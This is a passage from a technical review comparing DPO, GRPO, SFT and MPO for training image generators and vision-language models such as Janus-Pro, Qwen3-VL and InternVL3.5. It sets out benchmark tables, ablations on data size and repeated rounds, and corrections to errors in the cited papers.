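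DPO scored higher than GRPO on T2I-CompBench with every judge, by 2.0 to 7.8 points. GRPO scored higher on GenEval with all four judges tested there, by 0.6 to 1.9 points. The paper's text gives DPO's average lead on T2I-CompBench as 11.53%, but the table shows a lead of 5.0 points, or about 10% of GRPO's average score.

Neither DPO nor GRPO transferred much. DPO gained at least 15 points on T2I-CompBench but at most 2 on GenEval, and with two judges its GenEval score fell below that of the untrained model. GRPO gained 9 to 15 points on T2I-CompBench and 1 to 3 on GenEval. The two benchmarks test similar skills, so even a change in how the prompts were written was enough to lose most of the improvement.

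DPO also has an advantage that GenEval's overall score doesn't show. On prompts that give different colours to two objects, Janus-Pro scored 63.5 before training. DPO raised this to between 69 and 71 with every judge, while GRPO's results ranged from 59.5 to 67.5. GRPO did better at counting, raising the score from 54.4 to between 58 and 63, while DPO lowered it with three of the four judges. With every judge, DPO also lowered the position score, which GRPO raised. With ImageReward as the judge, DPO raised the spatial score on T2I-CompBench from 20.2 to 34.7 but lowered the position score on GenEval from 76.3 to 71.3. The model had apparently learned something about placing objects that depended on the wording or type of prompt.

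### The judge, more data and repeated rounds

The judge affected transfer at least as much as the training method. Replacing HPS with UnifiedReward raised DPO's GenEval score by 2.7 points and GRPO's by 1.8. Tong and colleagues conclude that DPO is more sensitive to the choice of judge. That is true on GenEval, but on T2I-CompBench GRPO's scores varied more (5.1 points, versus 3.9 for DPO).

They also measured how well three of the judges generalise by having each pick the best of four images for every GenEval prompt. The scores were 82.1 for HPS, 82.4 for ImageReward and 84.5 for UnifiedReward. The generators trained with these judges ranked in the same order under both DPO and GRPO, which suggests that training with a judge that generalises better produces a generator that generalises better. HPS and ImageReward were nearly tied, though, so the evidence comes mostly from UnifiedReward's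 lead. Picking the best of four images also gave higher GenEval scores than any of the trained models in the table, but it requires generating four images for each one kept.

Tong and colleagues then varied the amount of training, always with HPS as the judge.

| Training | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 |
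| Twice the data | 54.12 | 50.67 | 78.88 | 80.28 |
| Three times the data | 54.30 | 51.11 | 79.25 | 78.21 |
| 8 images per prompt | 55.17 | 51.06 | 79.24 | 80.29 |
| 16 images per prompt | 52.85 | 51.99 | 75.30 | 78.50 |
| One repeated round | 55.07 | 50.71 | 77.63 | 79.35 |
| Two repeated rounds | 55.19 | 51.30 | 78.16 | 78.79 |
| Three repeated rounds | 55.28 | 51.45 | 77.45 | 78.21 |

For DPO with 8 images per prompt, the paper lists a GenEval score of 55.17, which is the T2I-CompBench score repeated by mistake. The 79.24 shown here is the average of the paper's six GenEval category scores, and it matches the improvement reported in the paper's text.

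Repeated rounds of training are the closest test of whether fresh outputs matter. After each round of DPO, the researchers generated and judged new pairs with the updated model, which also became the new reference. DPO's GenEval score rose by 0.9 points after two repeated rounds, then lost most of that gain in the third. It should have risen more clearly if stale pairs were the main reason for DPO's weaker transfer. GRPO's score fell by about a point over three repeated rounds, so repetition did not reliably improve transfer for either method.

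A wider range of prompts helped DPO more. GPT-4o wrote additional prompts in the style of the originals, and with three times the data DPO scored about a point higher than GRPO on GenEval. But GRPO scored higher in the other seven set-ups in this table, and in an eighth with 12 images per prompt. GRPO therefore probably has a small advantage, but its size is uncertain because GRPO's score changed by 2 points between twice and three times the data, and the tables give no results from repeated runs.

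### Why another study found no gain

DPO's large gains on T2I-CompBench seem to contradict Rao and Rachuri, who found no improvement in Janus-Pro's images after DPO. The studies differ in the number of pairs, how the researchers chose them, and what they measured.

| | Tong and colleagues | Rao and Rachuri |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 5,600 | 288 |
| Chosen image | The judge's favourite of four Janus-Pro images | A real photograph |
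| Rejected image | The judge's least favourite of the four | A Janus-Pro image |
| Measure | Tests of objects, colours, positions and other details | CLIPScore, for overall fit with the prompt |
| Result | +15.3 to +19.3 on T2I-CompBench, −0.7 to +2.0 on GenEval | −0.13 for the 7B model |

The number of pairs is probably the most important difference. After Rao and Rachuri's short training run, the KL divergence from the reference model was 3.84 per answer for training on answer pairs, but only 0.041 per image for training on output-image pairs. The image generator had barely changed, so we can't infer from their results what larger-scale training would do.

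The choice of pairs matters too. Taking the best and worst of four images usually gives a clearer contrast than taking two samples, and Janus-Pro could plausibly make both images. Rao and Rachuri's second test, which used no photographs, had even fewer pairs and only two candidates per prompt. The measures may also disagree, because an image with a red car and a white motorcycle could get almost the same CLIPScore as one with the colours the right way round, while T2I-CompBench is designed to penalise the mistake.

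The two papers' results also agree more closely than the headline numbers suggest. With HPS or ImageReward as the judge, Tong and colleagues found no gain from DPO on GenEval either. Rao and Rachuri recommend online methods, or generators without discrete image tokens, as more promising than DPO. But Tong and colleagues used the same type of image tokens and got larger gains on T2I-CompBench from DPO than from GRPO, an online method.

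### SFT, DPO and GRPO for answering questions

In LVLMs, training on rejected answers as well as chosen ones often works better than SFT on the chosen ones alone. Shukla and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-v1.5 by training on only the chosen answers from their multi-image pairs. The average across BLINK, Mantis-Eval and NLVR2 rose from 43.70 to 46.92 with SFT and to 48.97 with DPO. SFT therefore achieved about 60% of DPO's gain. On NLVR2, DPO's lead over SFT was only half a point.

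These tests at least partly measure transfer, because the training tasks included family resemblance and arithmetic with shapes. The advantage over SFT is less consistent elsewhere, as in Kim and colleagues' tests on medical images. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison with supervised training for the same number of steps, Pair-DPO raised accuracy on individual NaturalBench questions by only 0.17 to 1.65 points.

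Song and colleagues report a clearer advantage for DPO. A model built on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model averaged 60.4 across 16 benchmarks after DPO on 3,000 pairs, compared with 59.5 after SFT on 40,000 examples. Some of the chosen answers were a poor fit for SFT, so the result does not mean that each pair is worth 13 SFT examples.

Shukla and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO, this time on Qwen3-VL-2B. The BLINK and Mantis-Eval column headings appear to be swapped, because the DPO scores match the paper's main results only when the headings are switched. The untrained model's BLINK score also differs, at 47.00 in this comparison and 51.61 in the main results. The table below corrects the headings and leaves the numbers as printed.

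| Test of Qwen3-VL-2B | Before training | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 47.00 | 53.92 | 61.29 |
| Mantis-Eval | 79.61 | 81.71 | 70.62 |
| NLVR2 | 49.71 | 50.61 | 61.73 |

GRPO beat DPO on two tests, but on the third, Mantis-Eval, it scored 9 points below the untrained model. If the paper's headings are right for the GRPO scores and wrong only for the others, the drop would still be on Mantis-Eval, but it would be 18 points.

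The NLVR2 result stands out because neither the untrained model nor the DPO version did better than guessing. But GRPO had three rewards: one for answers of about 20 tokens, one for following a set format, and one for similarity to the correct answer. The first two may have taught the model to answer in a form the scoring program could read. Shukla and colleagues attribute GRPO's uneven results to its sensitivity to the rewards and training settings. The experiment therefore compares DPO with GRPO under only one set of rewards, and it can't show how much GRPO's use of fresh outputs during training contributed.

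Other studies show that GRPO can improve scores on tests outside its training data. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on two such question-answering tests, from 84.2 to 87.4 on A-OKVQA and from 38.6 to 43.1 on SimpleVQA. In *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's scores from 74.0 to 83.9 on MMBench and from 43.1 to 57.3 on MMStar.

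These gains are much larger than the point or two by which DPO typically changed scores on fixed-answer tests. However, neither comparison includes DPO, and the rewards may explain much of the difference. Song and colleagues point out that GRPO depends on signals that a program can verify, such as the answer to a counting problem. Training on such rewards prepares a model better for a multiple-choice test than training on most DPO pairs does.

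Song and colleagues also compared GRPO with SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with each method, using code designed to train models to draw boxes around objects. The average score on the same 16 benchmarks was 65.9 after GRPO and 62.8 after SFT, with the largest difference on text and charts. The table doesn't include the score before training, so GRPO may have improved the model or SFT may have damaged it. In their main experiment, DPO beat SFT by a smaller margin, 1.7 points for a model of similar size, but the two experiments used different models and data, so this doesn't show that GRPO is better than DPO.

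### What developers of open models use

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes no DPO stage. After SFT, the developers train their smaller models to imitate a stronger one, then use reinforcement learning on text and images. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) also lists SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

Others use DPO or a variant first. *Ovis2.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the whole model with DPO and a likelihood term on the chosen answers, then using GRPO on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. The GRPO stage updates only the language model, to preserve general visual abilities. Of these two stages, only DPO can therefore change what the vision encoder detects.

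Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, follow SFT with mixed preference optimisation (MPO), which combines three losses:

L(MPO) = w₁ L(DPO) + w₂ L(quality) + w₃ L(SFT)

The quality loss trains the model to classify each answer separately as good or bad, and the weights *w* set the balance between the losses. The next stage is GSPO, an online method that calculates advantages as GRPO does but measures the change in probability over the whole answer instead of token by token. Song and colleagues' results suggest that MPO behaves much like DPO. On one of their smaller models, the average score was 59.4 after SFT, 61.0 after DPO and 61.5 after MPO.

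MPO also appears in *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025), where it follows SFT and is meant to improve performance outside reasoning tasks. The training set has 580,000 samples, including 400,000 from existing open datasets and 30,000 pairs that people ranked. *AMALIA-VL* (2026), about a model for European Portuguese, reports plain DPO as the third training stage. Its developers found few public preference datasets with images, so they made their own and added 100,000 samples from InternVL3.5's MPO data. These reports don't cover major open families such as Kimi, GLM and Gemma, so they show that DPO is still in use but not how common it is.

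In the most informative ablation, Wang, Gao and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 model with each method alone and with both in sequence, then averaged each version's scores on seven tests of reasoning and mathematics with images.

| Training after SFT | GPU hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| MPO | About 300 | 56.3 |
| GSPO, one pass | About 5,500 | 57.3 |
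| GSPO, two passes | About 11,000 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then GSPO | About 5,800 | 60.3 |

MPO achieved nearly three-quarters of the gain from one pass of GSPO in about a twentieth of the time. Using both worked better than doubling the GSPO training and took about half as long. If the 300 hours exclude the time spent generating answers, a team that had to make its own pairs would save less time. Wang, Gao and colleagues note that different models can share MPO's answers, so they don't have to be generated again for each model, although pairs made for one model do not always suit another.

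The same order, MPO and then GSPO, raised the average score at every model size from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. MPO added 1.7 to 3.7 points, and GSPO added another 2.9 to 9.6. The gains were less consistent on individual tests. On LogicVista, which tests logical reasoning with images, five of the eight models scored lower after GSPO than after MPO. The 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 56.4 to 59.7 with MPO, then fell to 55.7 with GSPO. All seven tests measure the reasoning that this training was meant to improve, so the ablation provides little evidence about whether either method transfers better to other abilities.

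*Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) compares SAPO, the online method its developers used on Qwen3-VL models, with GSPO and a variant of GRPO. SAPO performed best for the same amount of computing. But the paper did not test DPO, and of its four tests (mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and MathVision), only MathVision requires images.

*Apertus 1.5* (October 2026) shows that DPO can use newly generated answers. Its developers run ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, then online DPO using only the prompts from an existing dataset. They report that including the fixed-data stage improved the model's abilities in all areas. The finished model accepts images, but neither stage includes any, so any effect on its answers about images has to transfer from text. Other methods can produce such transfer. Qwen3-VL's developers report that training it to imitate a stronger model on text alone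 improved its reasoning about images as well as text.
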